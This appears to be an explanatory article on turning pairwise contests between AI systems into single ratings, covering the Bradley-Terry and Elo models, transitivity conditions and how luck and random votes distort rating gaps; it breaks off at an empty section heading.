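# Measuring AI capability on one scale from pairwise contests

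## How do pairwise contests become one number per contestant?

A pairwise contest sets two AI systems against each other and records which did better. A rating model uses many such results to compute one number per system, such that the difference between two numbers gives the probability that one system beats the other. Chess federations have ranked players this way since the 1960s, and AI researchers now use the same method for game-playing programs and chatbots. Part of the appeal is that the systems only have to compete with each other, so nobody has to design an absolute test of ability.

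The oldest kind of contest is a game whose rules settle who won. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Each pair of agents then played 1,024 matches, with each agent playing each colour in half of them. Open-ended conversation has no such rules, so a judge has to compare answers. On the public website Chatbot Arena, people see two models' replies to the same prompt and vote for the better one. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) report that the site collected over two million votes on more than 150 models in its first year. In a third kind of contest, one model writes a problem for another to solve. A simple scoring rule gives the win to the solver if it succeeds, and to the setter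 if the solver fails on a problem the setter can solve.

All of these contests can be described with the same table, the win-rate matrix. It has a row and a column for each contestant, and each cell holds the probability that the row's contestant beats the column's. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) defines it with one restriction, that the two cells for a pair add up to 1. Evaluators observe only counts of wins and losses, not the probabilities themselves. A hundred contestants make 4,950 pairs, but a rating model describes all of them with 99 free numbers, one fewer than the number of contestants because only differences between ratings matter. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reduction keeps the model simple but limits what it can express.

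### Four routes to the same idea

The psychologist Louis Thurstone was the first to turn pairwise comparisons into one number per item, in 1927, while trying to measure sensations and opinions. As *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes his model, each of two items produces an impression equal to its true strength plus a random error, and a person prefers the item whose impression is stronger. Thurstone assumed the errors follow the normal, bell-shaped curve.

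A year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a paper on chess, though many authors date it to 1929. An English translation, *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), opens with the usual tournament, in which all players meet each other equally often and are ranked by number of wins. Zermelo wanted a method for tournaments without this balance, where ranking by wins is unfair. He gave each player a positive "playing strength" and set a player's probability of winning equal to that player's strength divided by the sum of the two players' strengths. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, remarks that Zermelo simply asserted this formula as the natural choice.

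The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found Zermelo's formula independently in 1952, and it now carries their names. David and Edwards (2001) report in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* that Zermelo's paper came to statisticians' attention only in the mid-1960s, although Glickman found one citation from 1955.

Arpad Elo, a physicist who chaired the US Chess Federation's rating committee from 1959, may not have known of it either. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) assumes, much as Thurstone did, that a player's performances vary around an average along a normal curve. The US federation adopted his system in 1960 and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, in 1970.

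### The formula and its units

Give contestants A and B the positive strengths a and b. The Bradley-Terry model is then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

If A has strength 2 and B has strength 1, A wins two games in three, so the odds of A winning are 2 to 1. In general, these odds are a/b, the ratio of the two strengths. Their natural logarithm, called the log-odds, is ln a − ln b. Bradley and Terry advised readers to judge differences in strength by the logarithms of the strengths, which lie along a linear scale. The short note *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes this advice. The Rasch model is a closely related formula in which test questions take the place of opponents.

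An Elo rating is the same logarithm in other units, with 400 points standing for odds of 10 to 1:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

| Rating gap | Odds | Log-odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 30 | 1.19 to 1 | 0.17 | 54% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 2.30 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 4.61 | 99% |

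This is the logistic link function, which turns a difference in strength into a win probability. Elo's own tables come from the normal curve, but *Some comments on the Rating system*, an old FIDE handbook chapter, gives the logistic formula as a close approximation to the official tables.

Adding 500 points to every contestant's rating changes no prediction, so the choice of zero is a convention. Elo kept 2000 as the mark of a strong club player because American players were already used to it. Jones could instead use a perfect player as the anchor, a contestant whose rating stays fixed, because the program MoHex plays Hex perfectly on boards up to nine by nine. With MoHex at zero, every other agent's rating measures how far that agent falls short of perfect play.

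The formula also makes the strong assumption that odds multiply, and therefore that log-odds add. If A's odds of beating B are 2 to 1, and B's odds of beating C are 2 to 1, then A's odds of beating C must be 4 to 1. Real contestants may not behave this way, so the assumption has to be checked against the win-rate matrix.

### Fitting ratings to a set of results

The standard way to find the strengths is maximum likelihood, which chooses the set of strengths that makes the observed results most probable. In the Bradley-Terry model, if a contestant has won more games than expected under the current strengths, raising its strength makes the results more probable, and if it has won fewer, lowering its strength does. The likelihood is therefore highest when every contestant's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

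Take three contestants who play 15 games against each other, and two different sets of results.

| Pairing | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Fitted wins (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10–5 | 12–3 | 10–5 |
| A against C | 12–3 | 10–5 | 12–3 |
| B against C | 10–5 | 12–3 | 10–5 |

In both tournaments A wins 22 games, B 15 and C 8. Zermelo's procedure starts with any guess at the strengths, say 1 for everyone. Each contestant's new strength is its number of wins divided by a sum, to which every game it played adds 1 over the two players' combined strength. On the first pass that sum is 30 × ½ = 15 for everyone, so the new strengths are 22/15 = 1.47 for A, 1 for B and 8/15 = 0.53 for C. A second pass gives 1.62, 0.95 and 0.46. The ratio of A's strength to C's is 2.75 after the first pass, 3.50 after the second and 3.76 after the third. It settles at 4, and the ratio of B's strength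 to C's settles at 2.

The strengths 4, 2 and 1 satisfy the balance. A should win 4/6 of its 15 games against B and 4/5 of its 15 games against C, which gives 10 + 12 = 22 expected wins. A factor of 2 in strength is 120 points on the Elo scale, so with the average set to zero, the ratings are +120, 0 and −120.

Zermelo's procedure reaches the answer from any starting point, provided an answer exists (a result restated in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, 2026). It can be slow, but Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, found a faster version by regrouping the terms of the same equation. On artificial tournaments of 1,000 players, Newman's version needed 12 rounds on average, while Zermelo's took more than 1,200.

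In the second tournament, A beat B 12–3 and B beat C 12–3, yet A beat C only 10–5. This pattern doesn't affect the ratings, which are the same as in the first tournament, because the fit uses only the schedule and each contestant's total score. Glickman reports that, among models that turn a difference in log-strength into a win probability, Bradley-Terry is the only one whose fitted strengths always rank contestants in the same order as their total scores in a balanced round robin, where everyone meets everyone equally often. In such a tournament, the fit adds the spacing between contestants but doesn't change their order.

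The fit is useful when contestants face different opponents. Suppose a fourth contestant, D, plays 15 games, all against C, and wins 10. D has won 67% of its games and B has won 50%, but the fit gives both a strength of 2 because D played only C, the weakest contestant.

Hamilton and colleagues give a further argument for the formula. Of all the sets of win probabilities that reproduce every contestant's total, the Bradley-Terry set has the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so it assumes roughly the least beyond the totals. The argument makes the formula a sensible default but is not evidence that a given group of contestants follows it, as the second tournament illustrates.

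### Draws

As in chess, a draw usually counts as half a win for each side, and the ratings are fitted to the resulting fractional wins. Chatbot Arena handled tied votes this way too. The method is simple, but it loses information, since two systems that draw a hundred times look the same as two that win fifty each.

Other models give ties their own probability. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, the judge cannot tell two contestants apart when the difference between them falls below some threshold. In Davidson's 1970 model, one extra parameter sets how often evenly matched contestants tie, and ties become rarer as the gap widens. Ameli and colleagues tried both models on Chatbot Arena votes and found errors above 10% in the fitted ties. One parameter was evidently too few for chatbots, since letting the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair cut the error by two orders of magnitude.

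A variant that Zermelo hinted at counts every decisive game twice and every draw as one win and one loss. This gives the same strengths as counting each draw as half a win, but Glickman warns that doubling the number of games makes the ratings look more certain than they are.

### Updating after each game

Refitting everything whenever somebody plays was impractical for a chess federation in 1960. Elo's rule adjusts the old rating instead:

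new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

Suppose a contestant rated 1500 beats one rated 1600. The winner's expected score was 0.36, its chance of winning from 100 points behind. With K at 32, the winner gains 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points and moves to 1520.5, and the loser drops to 1579.5. A draw would have moved 4.5 points from the higher-rated contestant to the lower-rated one.

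K sets how quickly new results displace old ones. When Elo wrote, FIDE used a K of 10 for long events between players of stable strength. The US federation used 32 because its tournaments were short weekend events with a much more mixed field. FIDE estimates that new results replace old ones in about 75 games when K is 10 and in about 30 when K is 25.

Like the maximum-likelihood fit, the rule balances actual scores against expected scores, and a rating stops drifting only when the two agree on average. But the rule adjusts ratings in small steps, and the result depends somewhat on the order of the games.

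### When no finite rating exists

A contestant rated 400 points above an average opponent wins each game with probability 0.91, so it wins ten out of ten with probability 0.91 to the tenth power, about 39%. At 800 points above, the probability is 91%, and at 1,200 it is 99%. A higher rating always makes a perfect record more probable, so no finite rating fits best, and the fitted rating of a contestant that wins every game increases without limit. If a contestant loses every game, its fitted rating decreases without limit.

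The general condition for finite ratings that are unique once the zero is fixed is that, however one splits the contestants into two groups, each group contains someone who has beaten someone in the other. Zermelo gave this condition, and Lester Ford stated it cleanly in 1957. It fails if two groups never met, because one could then slide a whole group up or down without changing the fit. It also fails if the groups met but one group won every contest between them. The gap between the groups is then infinite, even if everyone inside each group has a mixed record. A single draw between the groups, counted as half a win for each side, is enough to satisfy the condition for that split.

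Real data fairly often fail to meet the condition. Newman used data on dominance contests among 66 wild vervet monkeys and left out three of the monkeys to make the problem solvable. Zermelo's remedy was to divide the tournament into smaller groups within which the ratings exist.

The more common remedy now is regularization, an extra term in the fit that pulls extreme ratings back toward the middle. Newman explains that one natural version is equivalent to giving every contestant two fictitious games against an average player, one won and one lost. No contestant is then undefeated, and all of them are connected through that player. FIDE (2023) does something similar for newcomers, adding two hypothetical opponents to the real ones and counting the result against them as a draw. ChessBase, a chess news site, gives the rating of these opponents as 1800. FIDE (2023) says the rating difference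 for a perfect score is indeterminate, and its conversion table lists 800 points as a notional value.

An undefeated contestant's regularized rating depends on how many games it has played, so it should be read with care. With the two fictitious games added and the opponent held at average strength, ten wins out of ten become eleven out of twelve, which puts the winner 417 points above the opponent. A hundred wins out of a hundred would put it 802 points above. The two ratings differ only because of the number of games, since both records are equally consistent with a contestant that never loses.

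## What must win rates satisfy for one scale to exist?

Evidence that a single scale exists has to come from the win-rate matrix, because the fitting methods described above return a rating for every contestant even when the ratings describe the results badly. Psychologists, economists and statisticians have found conditions on the matrix, ranging from lenient to strict, and worked out what kind of scale each one supports.

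Suppose A beats B in 60% of games and B beats C in 70%. How often A must beat C depends on which condition we impose on the win rates.

| Condition | Share of games A must win against C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70% |
| Independence, or the quadruple condition | more than 70% |
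| Additivity with the logistic link (the product rule) | exactly 77.8% |
| Additivity with the normal link | exactly 78.2% |

Below, P(a,b) is the probability that a beats b. A contestant has probability ½ of beating a copy of itself.

### Weak and moderate transitivity

Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that

if P(a,b) ≥ ½ and P(b,c) ≥ ½, then P(a,c) ≥ ½

If every triple satisfies this condition, we can rank the contestants so that nobody is more likely than not to lose to someone ranked lower. The condition supports only an order. Ratings of 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be 1, 10 and 11, because any increasing transformation of the numbers preserves the order. Such a scale is called ordinal, and it makes no sense to ask whether A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C on it.

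The condition fails when contestants beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Tversky (1969) showed in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that people's choices can also form consistent and predictable circles under specified experimental conditions. A circle can appear in pooled data even when no individual's choices contain one. If three judges rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

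Moderate stochastic transitivity has the same premise but asks for more:

if P(a,b) ≥ ½ and P(b,c) ≥ ½, then P(a,c) ≥ the smaller of P(a,b) and P(b,c)

If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, the win rates satisfy the weak condition but violate the moderate one.

One formula covers both conditions. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, writes it as

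P(a,b) = F( (u(a) − u(b)) / c(a,b) )

where u is a contestant's strength, F is an increasing link function, and c(a,b) measures how hard it is to tell that particular pair apart. Weak transitivity corresponds to letting c take any positive value for each pair. It is easy to see why this works. Take any strengths in the right order, and then choose c for each pair so that the formula returns the observed win rate. With a free number for every pair, the strengths carry no information beyond the order.

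Moderate transitivity, with a slightly stricter rule for ties, corresponds to a c that behaves like a distance, so the difficulty of comparing A with C is at most the sum of the difficulties for A–B and B–C. If A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, the strength gap from A to C is the sum of the other two gaps. The ratio of gap to difficulty for A–C is therefore at least the smaller of the ratios for A–B and B–C, and A's win rate against C is at least the smaller of A's win rate against B and B's against C. In a finite pool the strengths are still only ordinal, because one can stretch them and adjust F and c to compensate.

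### Strong transitivity and independence

Strong stochastic transitivity replaces the smaller of the two win rates with the larger:

if P(a,b) ≥ ½ and P(b,c) ≥ ½, then P(a,c) ≥ the larger of P(a,b) and P(b,c)

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, prove that this is equivalent to requiring that, if P(a,b) ≥ ½, then P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c) for every c. In other words, the better of two contestants does at least as well as the other against every opponent. If one sorts the rows and columns of the win-rate matrix from strongest to weakest, the entries never fall from left to right along a row and never rise down a column.

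Strong transitivity also makes win rates easier to estimate. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, studied how accurately one can recover a whole win-rate matrix from a single game per pair. Under strong transitivity, the average squared error of the best possible method shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of contestants, nearly as fast as under Bradley-Terry. Under the moderate or weak condition, the worst-case error is almost as bad as with no assumption. Their best method is hard to use in practice because it has to search through all possible orderings of the contestants.

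Strong transitivity can fail even when no programs beat each other in a circle. Suppose a developer takes a game-playing program and adds a trick that works only against the old version. The new version beats the old one in 90% of games, and each of them beats a third program in 60%. The order is clear, but strong transitivity requires the new version to beat the third program in at least 90% of games. Moderate transitivity still holds. In Si's formula, the two versions differ little in strength but are very easy to tell apart.

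Pooling different judges can produce the same pattern. Si gives an example from an experiment on snacks, in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Strong transitivity requires at least 84% for the last pair. Yet a population in which everybody has a fixed ranking and never wavers reproduces all three figures:

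| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Pooled votes can therefore violate the condition even if each judge's preferences fit on one scale. But Si reports that no mixture of people who each have a simple scale of their own could produce the 90%, 90% and 60% above.

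Independence is a close relative of strong transitivity:

if P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c), then P(a,d) ≥ P(b,d) for every d

In words, if A does at least as well as B against one opponent, A does at least as well as B against every opponent. Setting c equal to b gives Davidson and Marschak's version of strong transitivity. Independence is stricter about ties. If A beat C exactly 70% of the time, as B does, independence would require A and B to do equally well against B too. But A beats B 60% of the time, and B scores 50% against a copy of itself. This is why the table at the start requires A to beat C more than 70% of the time.

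Independence is the exact condition for what psychologists call simple scalability. A matrix is simply scalable if every contestant has one number u such that

P(a,b) = F(u(a), u(b))

where F rises with the first number and falls with the second. F needn't depend on the difference between the numbers. Amos Tversky and Edward Russo established the equivalence in 1969, and the argument is short. If such numbers exist, A does better than B against C only because u(a) is larger than u(b), and that inequality has nothing to do with C. Conversely, under independence the contestants come out in the same order whichever opponent one uses to compare them. One can therefore take each contestant's win rate against some fixed opponent as its rating, and let F be a lookup table that returns the observed win rate for any two ratings. The table never contradicts itself, because contestants with equal ratings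 have equal win rates against everyone.

This theorem holds for a pool of any size, but the resulting scale is still ordinal. If we apply any increasing function to the ratings and relabel the lookup table to match, every prediction stays the same.

### When differences in strength have a meaning

The usual rating formulas make a stronger claim, that the win probability depends only on the difference between two strengths:

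P(a,b) = F(u(a) − u(b))

Economists call these Fechner models, after the nineteenth-century psychophysicist Gustav Fechner. *Time will tell* (2018) notes that the logistic and normal links are special cases. In *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, Ryan (2019) orders the whole family from scalable models to Fechner models by adding axioms one at a time.

The characteristic condition for differences is the quadruple condition, so called because it compares four contestants:

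if P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d), then P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d)

The condition follows from the formula because if u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d), then rearranging shows that u(a) − u(c) is at least u(b) − u(d). Strong transitivity is the special case where d is the same contestant as c. P(c,d) is then ½, so if a is at least as likely as not to beat b, then a does at least as well as b against c.

Shah and colleagues give an example in which strong transitivity holds but the quadruple condition fails. Cars 1 to 4 travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and the more economical cars are also more comfortable. A buyer always picks the more economical car if it is better by at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise chooses mostly by comfort. Car 1 beats car 2 in 6 comparisons out of 8, and car 3 beats car 4 in 5 out of 8. The quadruple condition then requires car 1 to beat car 3 at least as often as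 car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 in only 7 comparisons out of 8, while car 2 always beats car 4 because it travels 12 kilometres per litre further. No spacing of the cars along a line can therefore reproduce these win rates, even though the cars have a clear order.

Gerard Debreu proved the main theorem in the other direction in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). He showed that, under three assumptions, contestants can be assigned strengths such that a larger difference in strength always means a higher win rate. Davidson and Marschak set out these assumptions. The first is the quadruple condition. The second is that there are no gaps among the contestants, so if one beats A 70% of the time and another 60%, then for every percentage in between, some contestant beats A at exactly that rate. The third is that P(a,c) varies continuously with P(a,b) and P(b,c).

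Building a ruler out of contestants shows why. Its marks are contestants X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, each of which beats the next 60% of the time. The no-gaps assumption guarantees that they exist, as long as the pool extends far enough. The quadruple condition implies that X₀ beats X₂ exactly as often as X₁ beats X₃, so contestants two steps apart have the same win rate anywhere on the ruler. The same argument works for three steps or more. Each contestant's position on the ruler is its strength, and a finer ruler, with steps of 55% or 51%, places the contestants that fall between the marks. Debreu's own proof, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (online edition 2013), is more geometric and derives the result from a theorem about three families of parallel lines. With the first contestant on one axis and the second on the other, pairs with equal win rates form contour lines. A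 difference scale exists if stretching the axes can make all the contours straight and parallel.

The strengths form an interval scale, on which differences can be compared but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Multiplying every strength by the same positive number and adding a constant preserves the theorem's link between differences and win rates, but a nonlinear transformation would break it. The data also determine the link function, since they give the win rate at each difference in strength.

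A finite pool of AI models doesn't include one at every level of capability. If one model beats another 60% of the time, there may be no third model exactly halfway between them. Successive checkpoints from a single training run might come close to filling every level, but a leaderboard of a hundred products from different companies has large gaps.

One consequence of the gaps is that the quadruple condition no longer guarantees that a scale exists. Davidson and Marschak point out that a difference scale requires more than this condition, even for fairly small finite sets. Each comparison of two win rates gives an inequality between two differences in strength, and several such inequalities can add up to a contradiction that no single use of the quadruple condition reveals. The full test for a finite pool is to sort all the win rates, write down the resulting inequalities, and check whether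 any set of strengths satisfies them all.

Second, even when a scale exists, choosing its zero and unit no longer determines every contestant's position. In the running example, suppose A beats C 75% of the time. We can infer only that the gap from B to C, at 70%, is larger than the gap from A to B, at 60%. With C at 0 and A at 1, B could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, because for each position some increasing link function reproduces all three win rates. Davidson and Marschak prove that for three contestants, leaving aside the tie described above, strong transitivity is enough for a difference scale to exist. Win rates among three contestants therefore can't test any stricter condition unless we fix the link function in advance.

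Fixing the link removes most of the freedom in the scores. From the 60% and 70% win rates alone, the logistic link puts B at 0.676 and the normal link puts it at 0.674. In a small pool, this precision comes from the chosen curve rather than from the win rates. Larger pools leave less freedom because each additional contestant adds inequalities that the scores must satisfy.

### The product rule

For the logistic link there is an exact test that works in a finite pool. The Bradley-Terry model holds if and only if odds multiply around every triple:

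P(a,b)/P(b,a) × P(b,c)/P(c,b) = P(a,c)/P(c,a)

In the running example, the odds of 1.5 and 2.33 multiply to 3.5, which is a win rate of 77.8%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, and this is the additivity condition that Bertrand and colleagues criticise as an assumption of Elo ratings.

The rule can also be stated in terms of circular results. If each pair plays one game, the probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must equal the probability that all three results are reversed. When A beats C 77.8% of the time, both probabilities are 9.3%. If A beat C only 70% of the time, the first would be 12.6% and the second 8.4%, which would break the rule. Under the Bradley-Terry model, single games can therefore produce circles by chance, as long as both directions are equally likely.

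The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the rule in 1959 from an assumption about choices among several options. His choice axiom, as Fang and colleagues state it, is that the relative likelihood of selecting one object over another does not depend on which other objects are present. Suppose a judge is 1.5 times as likely to pick A as B when only those two are on offer, and 2.33 times as likely to pick B as C when only those two are on offer. By the axiom, both ratios still hold when the judge picks the best of all three, so the judge is 1.5 × 2.33, or about 3.5, times as likely to pick A as C. By the axiom again, this ratio also holds when B is absent.

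The product rule is also sufficient, as long as no win rate is 0 or 1. To prove this, we can pick one contestant as a reference and define every other contestant's strength as its odds of beating the reference. By the product rule, the odds of A beating B are then A's strength divided by B's, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The proof needs no assumption about gaps because the formula fixes the link between ratings and win rates from the start. The strengths are unique up to a common factor, which only moves the zero of the rating scale, and the size of the unit is a matter of notation.

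Critics of Luce's axiom often cite a traveller who is indifferent between a car and a red bus. If the bus company adds an identical blue bus, the axiom implies that the traveller's chance of taking the car falls from a half to a third, though nothing relevant has changed. The objection is serious for choices among more than two options, but it doesn't apply to pairwise contests between identical copies, because every pair in the example is split 50–50, which satisfies the product rule.

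The product rule is a demanding condition. A pool of 100 contestants has 4,950 win rates, but the model has only 99 free numbers, so the other 4,851 win rates must match without further adjustment. Any other fixed link can be tested similarly, by applying its inverse to each win rate and checking whether the results add. For the normal curve, 60% corresponds to 0.253 and 70% to 0.524, and their sum of 0.778 corresponds to 78.2%, compared with 77.8% under the product rule. Distinguishing these two predictions would take about 45,000 games between A and C, even if the other two win rates were known exactly. A triple like this therefore cannot in practice settle which link is right, although it can show that both are wrong.

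A rating model with a fixed link function still produces ratings when the strength differences it infers from win rates don't add up. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that Elo ratings then depend on who plays whom.

### Strongly transitive results that no link can fit

Some matrices with a clean order are not close to any difference-based model, so no choice of link function removes the misfit. Shah and colleagues prove that for every pool of four or more contestants, there are strongly transitive matrices whose average squared distance from every difference-based model stays above a fixed positive number. That number is the same for all pool sizes and all link functions, so collecting more games or adding more contestants doesn't make the error go away.

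They built their bad matrices from blocks of contestants that behave like the four cars. In simulations with such a matrix, they compared Thurstone's model, which uses the normal link, with a method that smooths the matrix without assuming one strength per contestant. As the pool grew, the error of Thurstone's model levelled off, while the other method's error kept falling towards zero.

The theorem is about what strong transitivity permits, and it doesn't establish that chess players or language models produce such matrices. But as in the car example, an AI system's performance plausibly depends on more than one ability, and a large enough advantage in one of them can plausibly settle a contest on its own. There is also evidence from human choice in Ballinger and colleagues (1997), quoted by Shah and colleagues, who rejected every parametric link they tried but usually did not reject strong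 transitivity.

A matrix like this is in principle no problem for someone who only wants a ranking, because strong transitivity guarantees a consistent order. If every pair meets equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit recovers that order, since the better of two contestants has the higher total score, but its predicted win rates are still wrong. When strong transitivity fails, ratings can misorder contestants even if a clear order exists, as Bertrand and colleagues show for Elo.

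### Testing the conditions on noisy results

Evaluators can't test these conditions just by looking for violations in the observed win rates, because chance can produce violations even when the true win rates satisfy every condition. If three contestants each have a 50% chance of beating the others, their observed win rates will still differ slightly from 50%, and those differences will violate strong transitivity about three times in four, however many games they play. A hundred contestants make 161,700 triples, so testing each one separately with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 8,000 triples even if none were true violations.

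Davidson and Marschak asked 17 Stanford students to choose between small wagers. They showed each student each pair only once, because people in a pilot study had remembered their earlier choices and repeated them. A single choice per pair made it impossible to estimate any one probability, so they counted how many of 76 triples of wagers were circular for each student. If a student's choice probabilities were spread evenly over all possible values, 25% of the triples should be circular. The figure is 18.75% if the probabilities were spread evenly over the values that satisfy weak transitivity, and 13.75% for strong transitivity.

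The students averaged 10.4 circles in 76 triples, almost exactly the 10.45 expected under strong transitivity. Fifteen of the 17 students had fewer than 15 circles, the cutoff for accepting strong transitivity. All 17 passed the corresponding test for weak transitivity. But with 76 triples, the chance of error in either direction was 10% for the test of strong transitivity and 24% for the test of weak transitivity.

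Those error rates also depend on the assumption that the only alternative to a transitive student is one whose probabilities could be anything. But a student might prefer A to B 95% of the time, B to C 95% of the time and A to C 90% of the time, with the same pattern in every triple. This student violates both strong and moderate transitivity everywhere. Yet only about 9% of the triples would be circular, which is below the rate the test uses for a strongly transitive student, so the student would almost certainly pass. A test based on circles mostly measures whether people choose consistently, and consistent choices can still fail to fit on a scale.

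Later tests use repeated choices to measure how far the observed win rates lie from the nearest win rates that satisfy the condition. The statistics are difficult because the permitted set has edges and corners, and the win rates of the perfectly matched contestants above lie on one of them. Si explains that the standard bootstrap, which estimates noise by resampling the data, is unreliable at such points, and uses a different procedure that keeps its error rate wherever the true win rates lie. Si also tests whether a mixture of people, each with a simple scale, could have produced the data. For the snack choices and a second dataset of image-similarity judgements, differences between people were enough to explain the failures of strong transitivity.

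Even a sound test can miss large violations when there are few games. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 70% of the time. The product rule requires A to beat C 77.8% of the time, so the prediction for that pair is wrong by 70 points on the Elo scale. A standard 5% test of the product rule on this triple would detect the discrepancy only about one time in five with 100 games per pair, and more than nine times in ten with 1,000. Two million votes spread evenly over all pairs of 150 chatbots give about 180 votes per pair, enough to detect it roughly three times in ten. Testing the whole matrix at once has more power against violations that run through the entire pool, but it can still miss a few badly predicted pairs among thousands of well-predicted ones.

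## What does a gap of 100 points mean?

A contestant rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests, but the size of the gap depends on what the organiser counts as a contest. Suppose A wins 60% of single games against B, which is a gap of 70 points. If they play best-of-three matches instead, A wins in two games with probability 0.36 and in three games with probability 0.288, or 64.8% in total. The gap is then 106 points, and in best-of-five matches it would be 133, even though neither contestant's skill has changed.

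No fixed factor converts gaps from one format to another. Best-of-three matches multiply small gaps by about 1.5 and very large ones by nearly 2. A gap of 400 points in single games becomes 649 in matches, while a gap of 800 becomes 1,414, more than twice as much. If the Bradley-Terry model fits single games exactly, it generally can't fit matches exactly, so whether gaps add up depends on the format as well as on the contestants.

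### Luck and random votes

Suppose a coin flip decides half of all games and skill decides the rest. A contestant who wins 91% of the games decided by skill then wins only 70.5% overall.

| Gap without the coin | Win rate with the coin | Gap with the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57.0% | 49 |
| 200 | 63.0% | 92 |
| 400 | 70.5% | 151 |
| 800 | 74.5% | 186 |
| Unlimited | 75.0% | 191 |

Small gaps shrink by half, and no gap can exceed 191 points. If three contestants are spaced 400 points apart in skill, each neighbouring pair is now 151 points apart, but the top and bottom contestants are 186 apart rather than 302. A Bradley-Terry fit to a balanced tournament would place neighbours 115 points apart. It would predict too few wins for the better contestant in neighbouring pairs (66%) and too many for the top contestant against the bottom one (79%).

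Other kinds of luck distort the scale less. In Thurstone's model, luck is the random error in each performance. Doubling the size of that error halves every gap, so the gaps still add up. When a coin decides some of the games, the gaps no longer add up, because skill has no effect on those games.

In *Measuring skill and chance in games*, Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020) replaced a random half of the results in about 4.25 million chess games with chance outcomes and computed the ratings again. Among players with at least 25 games, the standard deviation of ratings fell from 171.7 points to 44.9. The arithmetic above would only reduce a gap of 172 points to 81. The extra shrinkage probably comes from the updating rule. Everyone started at zero, and noisier results call for a smaller K, which keeps players with few games near zero.

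The same researchers rated players of many other games. In two-player online poker, a player at the 99th percentile was only 122 points above one at the 1st percentile, compared with 869 points in chess and 1,299 in Go. A lead of 100 points therefore covers most of the range between those percentiles in poker but very little of it in Go. A poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent has a lead of 23 points and wins 53.3% of matches. After about 105 matches, that player has a 75% chance of being ahead, so if we counted a series of 105 matches as one contest, the lead would be 191 points instead of 23.

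A narrow spread of ratings can be a sign that chance matters a lot, which is how Duersch and colleagues treat it, but a game of pure skill would also have a narrow spread if its players were about equally good. Gregory Lewis makes this point about tennis and football in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Tennis ratings may spread more widely than football ratings because tennis matches reveal small differences in strength more reliably, or because tennis players differ more. The two explanations can be mathematically equivalent, so choosing between them requires evidence from outside the rating model.

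When judges must pick a winner but see no difference between two answers, luck affects the result. This can happen on prompts so easy that every model answers them well. If half the prompts are like this and judges vote at random on them, the table above applies unchanged.

On harder prompts, judges may be unsure only when the two models are close in quality, so random votes become rarer as the gap widens. Rao and Kupper's threshold model describes this case. If the threshold makes half of all votes between equal models random, a gap of 100 points shrinks to 76, a gap of 400 to 328 and a gap of 800 to 713. The gap never shrinks by more than 89 points. Additivity fails here too, but in the opposite direction, because two gaps of 400 shrink to a total of 656, which is less than 713. To correct for random votes, an evaluator would need to know which pairs and prompts lead to them. A "tie" button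 helps by recording votes that would otherwise be guesses.

### Rare upsets

The choice of link function makes little difference when contestants are evenly matched but a large difference when they are unequal. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A should beat C 98.8% of the time under the logistic link and 99.5% under the normal link. C would therefore win one game in 82 under the logistic link and one in 193 under the normal link. If C also beats D 90% of the time, D should beat A once in 730 games under the logistic link and about once in 16,600 under the normal link.

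Chess has enough games to compare such predictions with results. According to Lewis, the rating formula switched from the normal curve to the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. A few hundred contests per pair would be too few to reveal that difference. A gap of 1,000 points on a leaderboard is therefore mostly an extrapolation from closer pairs, and its size depends on which curve is used.

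### What a point costs in compute

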